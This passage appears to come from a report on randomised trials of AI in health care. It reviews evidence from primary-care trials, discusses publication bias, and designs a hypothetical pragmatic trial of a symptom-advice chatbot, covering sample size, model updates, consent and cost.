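Treatment improved most clearly for urinary infections, where the success rate rose from 75% to 80%, but that study was not randomised. Prompts based on AI predictions did not significantly increase the use of preventive HIV drugs. A tool for preventing falls improved how doctors and patients discussed decisions, but its effect on prescriptions was too uncertain to interpret.

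Only two trials measured patient outcomes. In one, 12% of children had an asthma attack with AI support and 15% without it, but the trial had only 184 children, so the tool could have cut the odds of an attack by almost two-thirds or nearly doubled them. In the other, 59.7% of patients with muscle or joint pain had a clinically important improvement in function with AI and 70.3% without it, although the difference was below the 15% that the investigators had set as important. Neither trial tested a tool that had been shown to improve detection, so it is unknown whether better detection by AI helps primary care patients.

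The two reviews also interpret the asthma trial differently. Ceccarelli and colleagues class its results as mixed, partly because doctors spent 3.5 minutes reviewing a child's records instead of 11.3. Jain and colleagues explain that these times were estimates from 28 doctors who answered a survey, and METR's first trial showed that such estimates can be very wrong.

In remote consultations, better predictions have not reliably led to more efficient care. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) covers six studies, none of which showed that AI reduced unnecessary referrals. In an experiment on diagnosing strep throat, AI improved clinicians' predictions, but they asked for more confirmatory tests. A single reviewer selected and rated all six studies, so this review is less reliable than the other two.

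### How the field has changed

No trials of AI prediction tools before 2019 used deep learning, the method behind modern image-reading software and LLMs. *Clinical impact and quality of randomized controlled trials* covered 65 trials of prediction tools published between 2010 and October 2020, of which only 11 used deep learning. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (Lam, Cheung and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 39 trials published up to July 2021. Only about a fifth of these were at low risk of bias, according to *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes*, which summarises the review's results.

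The largest of these reviews, *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024), included 86 trials published between January 2018 and November 2023 in which AI influenced patients' care. A smaller review, *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, found 19 trials published up to 2024.

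| Review | Trials | At a single centre | Favourable main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Clinical impact and quality of randomized controlled trials* | 65 | 51% | – |
| Lam and colleagues | 39 | 59% | 77% |
| Han and colleagues | 86 | 63% | 81% |
| *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* | 19 | – | 58% |
| Ceccarelli and colleagues | 54 | – | 74% |

The reviews share many trials, so their similar success rates are not independent confirmation. Ceccarelli and colleagues wrote that their success rate of 74.1% closely matched the 73.4% they attributed to Han and colleagues, and that this strengthened confidence in the result. But Han and colleagues reported a success rate of 81%. The 73.4% resembles a different statistic in their review, the share of successful trials that compared clinicians with and without AI (71%).

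Han and colleagues found that 69% of trials up to 2023 tested deep learning on medical images or video, and 43% were in gastroenterology. Four groups ran 24 of the 37 gastroenterology trials. Ceccarelli and colleagues searched up to 2026 but included only seven trials of polyp-detection software, so much of the apparent shift from imaging to chatbots reflects differences in which trials the reviews included.

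Only 22 of the 86 trials Han and colleagues reviewed reported participants' race or ethnicity, and 18 of those 22 were American. This makes it hard to tell whether a tool works equally well for everyone, especially if its developers trained it on data from a different population.

Reports also often omit the algorithm's version. Among 65 trials published after the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline appeared in 2020, a typical report met 90% of the guideline's requirements, but only about 20% of the reports included the version. Without it, a hospital considering a later version can't tell how much has changed since the trial.

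Research on LLMs has grown quickly, but few studies are trials. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Exam-style tasks were used in 1,704 studies, simulated scenarios in 1,857 and data from real patients in 1,048. Only 19 of the 4,609, or about one in 240, were prospective randomised trials.

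### Trials that never appear

Publication bias arises when researchers are more likely to publish favourable results than unfavourable ones. It inflates the success rate in any review of published trials:

published odds of success = actual odds × (chance of publishing a success / chance of publishing a failure).

Han and colleagues found 70 favourable trials and 16 others, so the odds of a favourable result among published trials were 70/16, or about 4.4. If researchers were twice as likely to publish a favourable result as any other, the odds among all trials, published or not, would be 2.2, so 69% would be favourable. If they were four times as likely, 52% would be favourable.

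Nobody knows the real ratio for AI trials. Han and colleagues cite a review of 627 registered AI trials, only nine of which could readily be matched to a publication. The results of most registered trials were therefore unavailable or hard to find. This does not mean that researchers hid them, since many of the other 618 trials were probably still running and matching registrations to papers is difficult.

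In a table from the review by Ceccarelli and colleagues, 18 of the 21 trials with fewer than 100 participants were positive, compared with 21 of the 33 larger ones. Small trials are less likely to detect a real effect, so they should be positive less often if they test similar tools. The reverse pattern is another hint of publication bias, because a small trial with a disappointing result is easy to abandon or leave unpublished. The difference could also be due to chance, or to small trials measuring outcomes that are easier to change.

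### Do more pragmatic trials find smaller effects?

No review appears to have scored AI trials on PRECIS-2 and compared the scores with effect sizes to test whether more pragmatic trials find smaller effects. There are good reasons to expect that they do. People may use the tool less when nobody reminds them, and *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* notes that a more varied group of patients can dilute an effect.

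In the neighbouring field of mobile health, *Assessing the Pragmatic Nature of Mobile Health Interventions Promoting Physical Activity* rated how pragmatic 22 app-based programmes were and found an average score of 2.93 out of 5. Only three were mainly pragmatic, which would leave very few for a comparison of effects.

Comparing trials of different AI tools can't show whether the conditions of use change a tool's effect, even with many more trials. Suppose the explanatory trials mostly tested whether software finds polyps, while the pragmatic ones mostly tested whether chatbots relieve depression. Larger effects in the explanatory trials could then come from the software, the disease or the outcome rather than the conditions of use. The outcome is a particular problem because trials score as more pragmatic on PRECIS-2 when their outcomes matter to patients, and those outcomes are often harder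 to improve than proxies. Pragmatic trials could therefore show smaller effects even if a tool worked equally well in both settings.

Comparing results for the same tool and outcome is more informative. GI Genius raised adenoma detection almost as much, in relative terms, in the VA's routine practice as in the pooled randomised trials, so its effect seems to have shrunk little, if at all. Reviewers could extend this comparison to the dozens of trials of polyp-detection software and have raters score each trial's design without knowing its results. But hospitals and patients would still differ from trial to trial. A trial could give a firmer answer by providing every clinic with the same tool and randomly choosing which clinics also received training, reminders and technical help.

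## How to design a pragmatic trial of an AI system

Suppose that a network of 60 clinics, with 300,000 registered patients, is considering a chatbot that advises people about symptoms. At present, anyone who contacts a clinic about a new symptom reaches a receptionist, who books an appointment or asks a nurse to call back. The network would offer all these people the chatbot first, but they could skip it and go straight to the receptionist. The chatbot would recommend self-care, a routine appointment, an urgent appointment or the emergency department. If each clinic gets about 100 contacts a week about new symptoms, a six-month trial would cover about 156,000 of them. Real trials have run into most of the problems that this hypothetical one would face.

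### The decision and the people it affects

Managers should first write down the decision the trial will inform, because most other design choices depend on it. Here they are deciding whether to offer this chatbot in all 60 clinics next year, alongside the existing staff. If they wanted to replace the nurses, the chatbot clinics would have to work without nurses during the trial. If they had already decided to buy a chatbot and were choosing which one, every clinic in the trial could have one. A trial designed for one of these decisions provides weak evidence for the others.

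Everyone who contacts a clinic about a new symptom should be eligible, including people who read poorly or dislike chatbots. The trial should exclude only people the network would exclude in ordinary use, such as callers who are clearly in an emergency. Limiting the trial to confident smartphone users would raise uptake and reduce the sample needed, but it would hide any effect on people who struggle with the chatbot. Including everyone will make the average effect smaller, since many people will ignore the offer.

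Patients should not have to volunteer for the trial. The offer to use the AI system appears on the ordinary booking page, and people who phone get a link by text message. Inviting patients to join a study would allow longer questionnaires, but those who accepted would tend to be enthusiasts.

Automatic recruitment can also bias the comparison, because a chatbot that answers at midnight may attract people with minor complaints who would not otherwise have contacted the clinic. Suppose that the control clinics have 1,000 contacts, and that 700 of these patients (70%) get the right level of care. The chatbot clinics get the same results from 1,000 similar patients, but are also contacted by 200 people with colds, 190 of whom rightly stay at home. Their rate is then (700 + 190) / 1,200, or 74%, even though the chatbot has not improved anyone's care.

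To limit this, the network could avoid advertising the chatbot and offer it only after a patient has started an ordinary request. Researchers should also compare the number of contacts in the two arms. If the numbers differ, it is safer to analyse all 300,000 registered patients, because researchers can fix that list before randomising. But most of those patients won't contact a clinic during the trial, so any effect will be much harder to detect.

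### Whether to randomise clinics or patients

Randomising patients would be cheaper and need roughly 40% fewer follow-up interviews. But patients of the same clinic compete for its appointments. If the chatbot persuades some people to stay at home, everyone else gets an appointment sooner, including the control patients, so the trial would miss part of the benefit. Receptionists would also have to run two systems at once.

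Randomising whole clinics, 30 with the chatbot and 30 without, avoids both problems. Researchers should first group the clinics by size and past emergency visits, then randomise within each group. This makes it less likely that one arm gets most of the busy clinics, as may have happened in the Nairobi trial. They should also count each patient under the clinic where the patient was registered at the start, even if the patient later goes to another.

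### Usual care and ordinary support

The control clinics carry on as usual. A more explanatory trial would give control patients a symptom questionnaire but no advice. This would isolate the value of the advice, because describing symptoms may itself help people decide what to do. The network would be buying the questions and the advice together, so its trial doesn't need to separate their effects. However, a good result won't show which part of the chatbot to keep.

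Training should also match ordinary use, so receptionists get the supplier's standard session and patients get its help page. The chatbot might then fail for a reason that better training would have fixed, but the trial should include extra help, such as a coordinator at each clinic, only if managers would keep paying for it afterwards.

### Measuring care against need

The primary outcome is whether patients got the level of care they needed within seven days of contacting the clinic. Counting visits would be cheaper but, as in the Rosie trial, would not separate necessary visits from unnecessary ones.

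Appointment and hospital records show where patients sought care. On day eight, a nurse phones a random sample of patients and asks a standard set of questions about their original symptoms. Two doctors then read the nurse's notes and decide what level of care those symptoms called for. Neither the nurse nor the doctors know which arm the clinic is in. The doctors should judge the symptoms, not the final diagnosis, because someone with crushing chest pain was right to go to hospital even if the cause was indigestion.

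If the doctors judged need from the patients' original messages, the trial would not have to pay for the calls. But a chatbot transcript would usually mention more symptoms than a receptionist's note, so the doctors might judge need to be greater in the chatbot arm even if patients in both arms were equally ill. The calls avoid this bias, although by day eight patients know how the illness turned out and may describe it differently.

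An LLM could replace the doctors at lower cost, but its judgements might shift if the supplier updated it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of model versions on essay grading. Measured agreement rose after two of the updates and fell after two others. A team that uses an LLM to score interviews should score them all with the same version at the end of the trial.

Records also miss care outside the network, such as a visit to a pharmacist. If the chatbot often recommends pharmacists, the records will understate how much care its users received. The nurse should therefore ask about care elsewhere so that researchers can estimate how much the records miss in each arm.

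Patients can get too little care or too much, and the primary outcome counts both as failures. Too little care is usually more dangerous, so the team should also report it separately as a safety outcome. If 8% of patients in both arms get too little care, the sample planned below would give a confidence interval for the difference between arms of about two percentage points either side of zero. That is precise enough to rule out a large increase but not a small one. The team can use the records of all 156,000 contacts to track rare and serious events, such as emergency admissions, at little additional cost.

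### Sample size and the 0.005 threshold

The main analysis is by intention to treat and allows for differences between clinics. Suppose that 70% of control patients get the right level of care and that the network wants to detect a rise to 75%. If only half the patients use the chatbot, it has to improve their rate by 10 percentage points to produce that rise.

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur less than 5% of the time if the chatbot had no effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, because mistakes in a young field can set bad precedents.

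The significance threshold matters most when few of the tools under test work. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI tools work, and that each trial has an 80% chance of detecting one that does. At a threshold of 0.05, the trials will identify 80 of the working tools but also produce 45 false positives among the other 900, so 36% of the significant results will be wrong. At 0.005, they will produce four or five false positives, about 5% of the significant results.

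The network can't easily afford this protection. The table uses the Nairobi trial's sample-size formula and assumes 60 clinics, an 80% chance of detecting the rise, an intra-cluster correlation of 0.01 and a cost of $25 per interview, including the doctors' review.

| Threshold | Interviews per clinic | Total interviews | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71 | 4,260 | $106,500 |
| 0.005 | 238 | 14,280 | $357,000 |

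The stricter threshold requires more than three times as many interviews here because, as in Nairobi, each additional patient in the same clusters adds less information than the last. If patients were independent, it would require 1.7 times as many.

The framework allows a less strict threshold for direct replications and for pre-registered trials with more than 1,000 people per arm. The cheaper plan has 2,130 patients per arm, equivalent to about 1,250 independent patients, so it would qualify. But the guideline on sample size sets the planning threshold at 0.005 or lower and does not repeat the exception. EAGLE, the ECG trial with more than 22,000 patients, had a p-value of 0.007 and would not have met the strict threshold.

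Smaller studies are much further from meeting it. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run studies of how LLMs affect human performance. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. The framework suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 330 to 590 participants at a significance threshold of 0.005, or about 200 to 350 at 0.05.

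For the network, planning the trial with a significance threshold of 0.05 seems reasonable. Managers have to choose a service whatever the p-value, and a very strict threshold favours the existing one even if the chatbot is cheap and probably better. They should look mainly at the size of the effect and its confidence interval, which the framework also emphasises. The 0.005 threshold is more useful for a claim that chatbots in general improve care.

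### Rules for stopping early

During the trial, an independent committee should see the results for each arm, but the researchers should not. Under the framework's guidelines, the team sets numerical limits in advance that trigger a review of the trial, a pause in enrolment or an end to data collection.

In the chatbot trial, two doctors could review the transcript whenever the chatbot advised a patient to stay at home and a hospital admitted that patient within seven days. If they found a fault likely to recur, such as failing to recognise signs of a stroke, the network would pause the chatbot at every clinic. The doctors should also review similar admissions from the control clinics, because receptionists and nurses make mistakes too, and reviewing only the chatbot's mistakes could make it look more dangerous than usual care.

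The committee could also compare the arms once, halfway through, and stop the trial for benefit only if the p-value were below 0.001. The threshold is strict because each additional comparison raises the risk of a false positive. Stopping early would also leave less evidence about rare harms. Low uptake is no reason to stop, because managers need to know about it.

### When the model changes during the trial

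An AI supplier may change its model, the model's instructions or its safety filters during a trial without telling anyone, whereas a drug stays the same. Of the nine problems raised in their interviews, Paskov and colleagues rated only this one as specific to LLMs. One researcher noticed a model refusing requests that it had previously handled, and could no longer access the earlier version.

| Approach | What the trial estimates | Main cost |
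|---|---|---|
| Freeze the version | The effect of one known chatbot | The version may be out of date by the end |
| Allow updates under a stated rule | The effect of a chatbot that the network maintains | The result doesn't belong to any one version |
| Randomise between versions | The effect of having a chatbot, and the difference between versions | More interviews and two systems to run |

Freezing the model during the trial gives the clearest answer. *Conversational AI for Automated Patient Questionnaire Completion* (2026) recommends using a dated snapshot of the model, because instructions that worked with GPT-4o failed or needed adjusting with GPT-5. The network's contract should guarantee access to the snapshot until the trial ends. The team could also send the chatbot the same test questions every day and check whether the answers change. But a frozen chatbot keeps its faults, and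 it would be wrong to leave a dangerous fault in place to protect the trial's design.

The network could instead allow updates under a written rule. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) recommends specifying which parts may change, how the team will record each version, what tests an update must pass, when to withdraw it and who is responsible. For example, the network could allow corrections to the chatbot's instructions after tests on 500 past cases, but prohibit changing the underlying model. All the chatbot clinics should adopt an update on the same day, and the software should record which version each patient used.

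The comparison with the control clinics remains fair after an update, but the trial then measures the effect of a changing service. Differences between patients seen before and after the update could be due to the flu season rather than the update. It is fairer to compare the gap between the arms before the update with the gap after it, but detecting a change in the gap takes about four times as many interviews as detecting a gap of the same size.

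Randomising in stages gives a better comparison of versions. When a major new model appears, the team could randomly assign each patient in the chatbot clinics to the old or new version. Patients wouldn't know which version they had, and patients on different versions could share a clinic without much contamination. Detecting a rise from 75% to 80% would take about 1,100 interviews per version. If the new model appeared halfway through the trial, the network would need about 1,100 extra interviews, costing roughly $28,000.

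Another staged design introduces the chatbot at different clinics on randomly chosen dates until every clinic has it. Managers may prefer this because nobody misses out. However, most of the data with the chatbot would come from later months and newer versions, so the analysis would depend more on how well the researchers adjusted for changes over time.

The most practical plan for this network is to freeze the model, allow safety corrections under a written rule, and randomise patients between versions if a major release comes out. In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) object to freezing in general because LLMs can learn from their users. They argue that a trial should treat the whole changing system as the intervention, including its users and the way it learns. But they accept that this may be too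 risky for autonomous systems with no human in the loop. A chatbot that tells patients to stay at home without a clinician checking its advice fits that description fairly well.

### When control patients use public chatbots

Patients at the control clinics can ask a public chatbot about their symptoms. Some of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested restricting laptops, blocking websites and offering an "amnesty" after the study, when participants could admit to using AI without penalty. Blocking access would suit a trial that measures what AI adds to unaided human judgement, but public chatbots are part of usual care in this network.

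The network should therefore leave them alone and measure their use in both arms. At the end of the day-eight call, the nurse can ask whether the patient consulted an AI system before deciding what to do, and which one. The question should mention AI answers in search results, since some people won't think of reading these as using a chatbot. Asking a sample of patients before the trial would show whether use was already rising.

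Suppose that a share u of patients use the clinic's chatbot and gain c percentage points from it. Public chatbots give their users g points, and shares p₁ and p₀ of patients use them in the chatbot and control arms. If the benefits simply add up,

difference between the arms = u × c + (p₁ − p₀) × g.

Without public chatbots, the difference between the arms would be 5 points if half the patients in the chatbot arm used the clinic's chatbot and gained 10 points each. If public chatbots help by 6 points, and 10% of the chatbot arm and 30% of the control arm use them, the difference is 5 − 0.2 × 6 = 3.8 points, which is the gain the network can expect from its purchase. If use of public chatbots later doubles in both arms, the gain falls to 2.6 points, even though the clinic's chatbot is as good as before.

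The effect g could also be negative. If public chatbots give frightening or careless advice, steering patients to a better one would produce a larger gain. The trial can't estimate g by comparing control patients who used a public chatbot with those who didn't, because worried patients may be more likely to use one.

It is still worth preventing patients from using the chatbot under test if their clinic was not assigned to it. The network could require patients to log in, which it would probably do anyway to protect their records.

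As AI use spreads, control arms without it may become unrealistic and hard to recruit, as METR found with programmers. *Cyborg evals* proposes comparing people who use current AI with people who use the next generation. If most of the network's patients already used public chatbots, it could run such a trial by giving the control group a link to a good public one. That trial would show how the clinic's own chatbot compares with the public one, but not whether either is better than a receptionist.

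### What carries over to a newer model

By the time the network publishes its results, the supplier will probably be selling a newer model, but that won't make every finding obsolete. A researcher told Paskov and colleagues that journal reviewers may ask for results with another model, although that would mean recruiting a new group of people.

| Finding | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| How often records miss care elsewhere | Probably, unless local services change |
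| Which symptoms patients leave out of their first message | Largely, because the model hasn't replied yet |
| How many patients accept the offer | For a while, though familiarity with AI will change it |
| How often patients follow the advice | Partly, since it depends on tone and clarity |
| Whether the advice is accurate and safe | No, retest it |
| Whether patients get the care they need | Retest it if the advice or conversations change much |

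An inexpensive way to start retesting is to give the new model the first messages that patients sent during the trial and have doctors compare its replies with the old model's. The team can't replay whole conversations, because patients' later messages responded to the old model's questions. If the new model's replies are clearly less safe, the network should reject the update. If they differ in other important ways, randomising patients between the two versions is the better test.

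*Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) evaluates software that matches patients to clinical trials. It treats any substantial change to the model or its instructions as a new version that needs local testing before clinical use. This rule is sensible for the chatbot too, as long as the testing doesn't always require another six-month trial.

### Consent and oversight

When researchers randomise clinics, patients can't choose their arm without changing clinic. Each clinic's managers agree to randomisation, and an ethics committee decides whether their agreement is enough. Patients can still decide whether to use the chatbot, whether researchers may use their records and whether to answer the nurse's questions.

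If patients in the chatbot clinics had to give written consent before using it, those who signed would probably be keener on technology than the average control patient. Including only them in the analysis would weaken the comparison. It is better to display the same notice about patient records in every clinic, give patients an easy way to withhold theirs, and ask for spoken consent at the start of the nurse's call. Patients should see on the chatbot's first screen that it is an AI system, what it stores and how to reach a person. The drawback is that some patients will miss the notice about their records, and an ethics committee may ask for more.

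A committee can sometimes waive individual consent, as Emory University's review board did for PRECISE, a trial of an algorithm that identifies patients with sepsis who may do better with a particular type of intravenous fluid. Morrison, Overley and colleagues (2026), in *Development to implementation to evaluation*, report that the board considered the risk minimal and thought it impracticable to ask for consent during emergency treatment. Neither reason applies easily to the chatbot. PRECISE showed its advice to clinicians, who could dismiss it, while the chatbot advises patients directly, and a patient who is typing a message has time to read a notice. PRECISE also randomised patients rather than clinics. The network has a stronger case for waiving consent to the use of records than to the use of the chatbot.

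A trial still needs oversight after ethical approval, especially if the model changes. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, a scoping review, warns that updating an algorithm before validating the new version may put patients at risk. Fosset and colleagues recommend a team with a clinician, a data scientist, a statistician, a regulatory specialist and a patient or community representative. This would be expensive for 60 small clinics, though one team could oversee several AI tools.

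### When a pragmatic trial is premature

A pragmatic trial of a chatbot is premature if a cheaper test could still show that the chatbot is unsafe or unusable. For AI that predicts risks, Fosset and colleagues recommend tests on past data, then a feasibility study, a pilot at one centre and a pragmatic trial at several. Low-risk tools that have already done well elsewhere can go straight from the feasibility study to monitored use. Fosset and colleagues consider their framework necessary but insufficient for LLMs, whose replies to the same question can vary.

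*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends starting with a shadow deployment, in which the LLM runs alongside the existing service and nobody acts on its output. Morrison and colleagues found a serious error this way before starting PRECISE. In four of 25 test cases, the software had treated missing vital signs as zeros. A chatbot is harder to test silently because it has to ask patients questions. The network could first give the chatbot records of past nurse calls, then let it talk to patients while a clinician watches, as in the Boston study of AMIE.

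A small pilot can also reveal problems with the setting. Fosset and colleagues describe software in Thailand that detected eye disease in diabetics. It was as accurate as a specialist on past images, but in clinics it rejected images taken in poor light and timed out when the internet was slow. A pilot would let the network find such faults at two clinics rather than 30.

The network should also wait if the supplier is still rewriting the chatbot every week or if researchers can't yet obtain hospital records. If managers will buy the chatbot whatever the result, a pragmatic trial can't help them decide, and they should spend the trial's budget on monitoring the chatbot's safety instead.

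### What the guidelines require

Two checklists cover how to describe a medical AI trial. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents SPIRIT-AI, which adds 15 items to the standard checklist for trial protocols. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the checklist for published results. Most of the added items are the same in both.

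| Requirement | What the network would describe |
|---|---|
| Intended use and users | Advice on where to seek care, for patients with new symptoms |
| Fit with the setting | Booking software, internet access and any changes at each clinic |
| Version | The model, its instructions and filters, with dates |
| Input | Languages accepted, and what happens if a patient stops halfway |
| Human involvement | Skills and training that patients and receptionists need |
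| Output and its use | Four levels of care, and whether receptionists see the recommendation |
| Errors | How the team finds and analyses dangerous advice, or why it doesn't |
| Access | Whether others can use the chatbot or its code |

Researchers following SPIRIT-AI also describe existing evidence about the system, and those following CONSORT-AI report whether its version changed during the trial. The groups that wrote the two checklists left out systems that learn continuously because they knew of no real examples in health care. The checklists improve how trials are described but don't tell researchers which design to choose, so a trial with an irrelevant outcome and 20 participants could satisfy every item.

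*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives much more advice on design, and its guidelines also cover trials outside medicine. Its five principles ask whether a trial measures the right thing, whether AI caused the difference, to whom the result applies, how strong the statistical evidence is, and whether others can check and repeat the work. Among other things, the guidelines tell researchers to:

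- choose a single primary outcome in advance, or a composite with justified weights
- measure participants' experience with AI before randomising them
- track AI use in both arms, with intention-to-treat as the main analysis
- report harms such as loss of skill and excessive reliance on AI
- write down how they expect the AI to work and how it might fail

Most of these rules suit the network, but some are better suited to explanatory trials. One guideline recommends interfaces that are identical except for the AI, and another advises against combining AI with additional training. But a clinic that will buy the interface and training along with the model should test them together. Measuring each patient's experience with AI in advance is also impractical when 156,000 contacts arrive through ordinary booking, though the network could survey a sample.

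Nobody has pilot-tested the framework or shown that following it improves research. It has no reduced version for small teams, because its guidelines depend on one another. The interviews by Paskov and colleagues provide some practical support for its concerns about changing models, contamination and participants' differing skill with AI. But the interviews are a limited guide to trials in clinics, because seven of the 16 studies discussed examined possible misuse by attackers and only one interviewee worked for an AI company.

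### Reducing the cost

Running a trial inside the health record system can save much of the labour. In PRECISE, the system screened patients, applied the algorithm, randomised those who qualified and showed the alert. Morrison and colleagues report that it screened 361,522 emergency visits at six hospitals, found 8,395 eligible patients and randomised 2,012. At five minutes per visit, screening alone would have taken staff about 30,000 hours. They also report a substantial reduction in staffing costs but give no figure.

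The network's booking system could offer the chatbot at the assigned clinics, record the version and link each contact to later visits. Interviews would still be necessary because records can't show what care people needed if they never saw anyone. PRECISE also shows the limits of this approach. Its algorithm was simple enough to rewrite in the record system's own scoring rules, and the system missed fluids that clinicians ordered aloud.

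Organisations can also share the cost of testing. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes FRAME, a forum based at Virginia State University that plans to test commercial AI systems for several organisations at once. Sponsors would pay for large remote panels of people who use a system in realistic scenarios and report when they relied on it, worked around it or gave up. Scripted conversations would use the same scenarios, so sponsors could see where simulated results differ from those with real people. A second part of FRAME would turn the results into common measures, such as how much rework a system creates.

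FRAME could help the network reject a confusing chatbot before paying for a trial, but it couldn't replace the trial because its scenarios are invented. It is still mostly a plan, and there are no results showing whether its measures predict what happens in a clinic.

A roll-out that would happen in stages anyway may be the cheapest opportunity for a randomized trial. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that companies often can't give a new tool to everyone at once. If the network's supplier can set up only 30 clinics in the first six months, the network can choose those clinics at random, as the VA did with GI Genius, at almost no extra cost.
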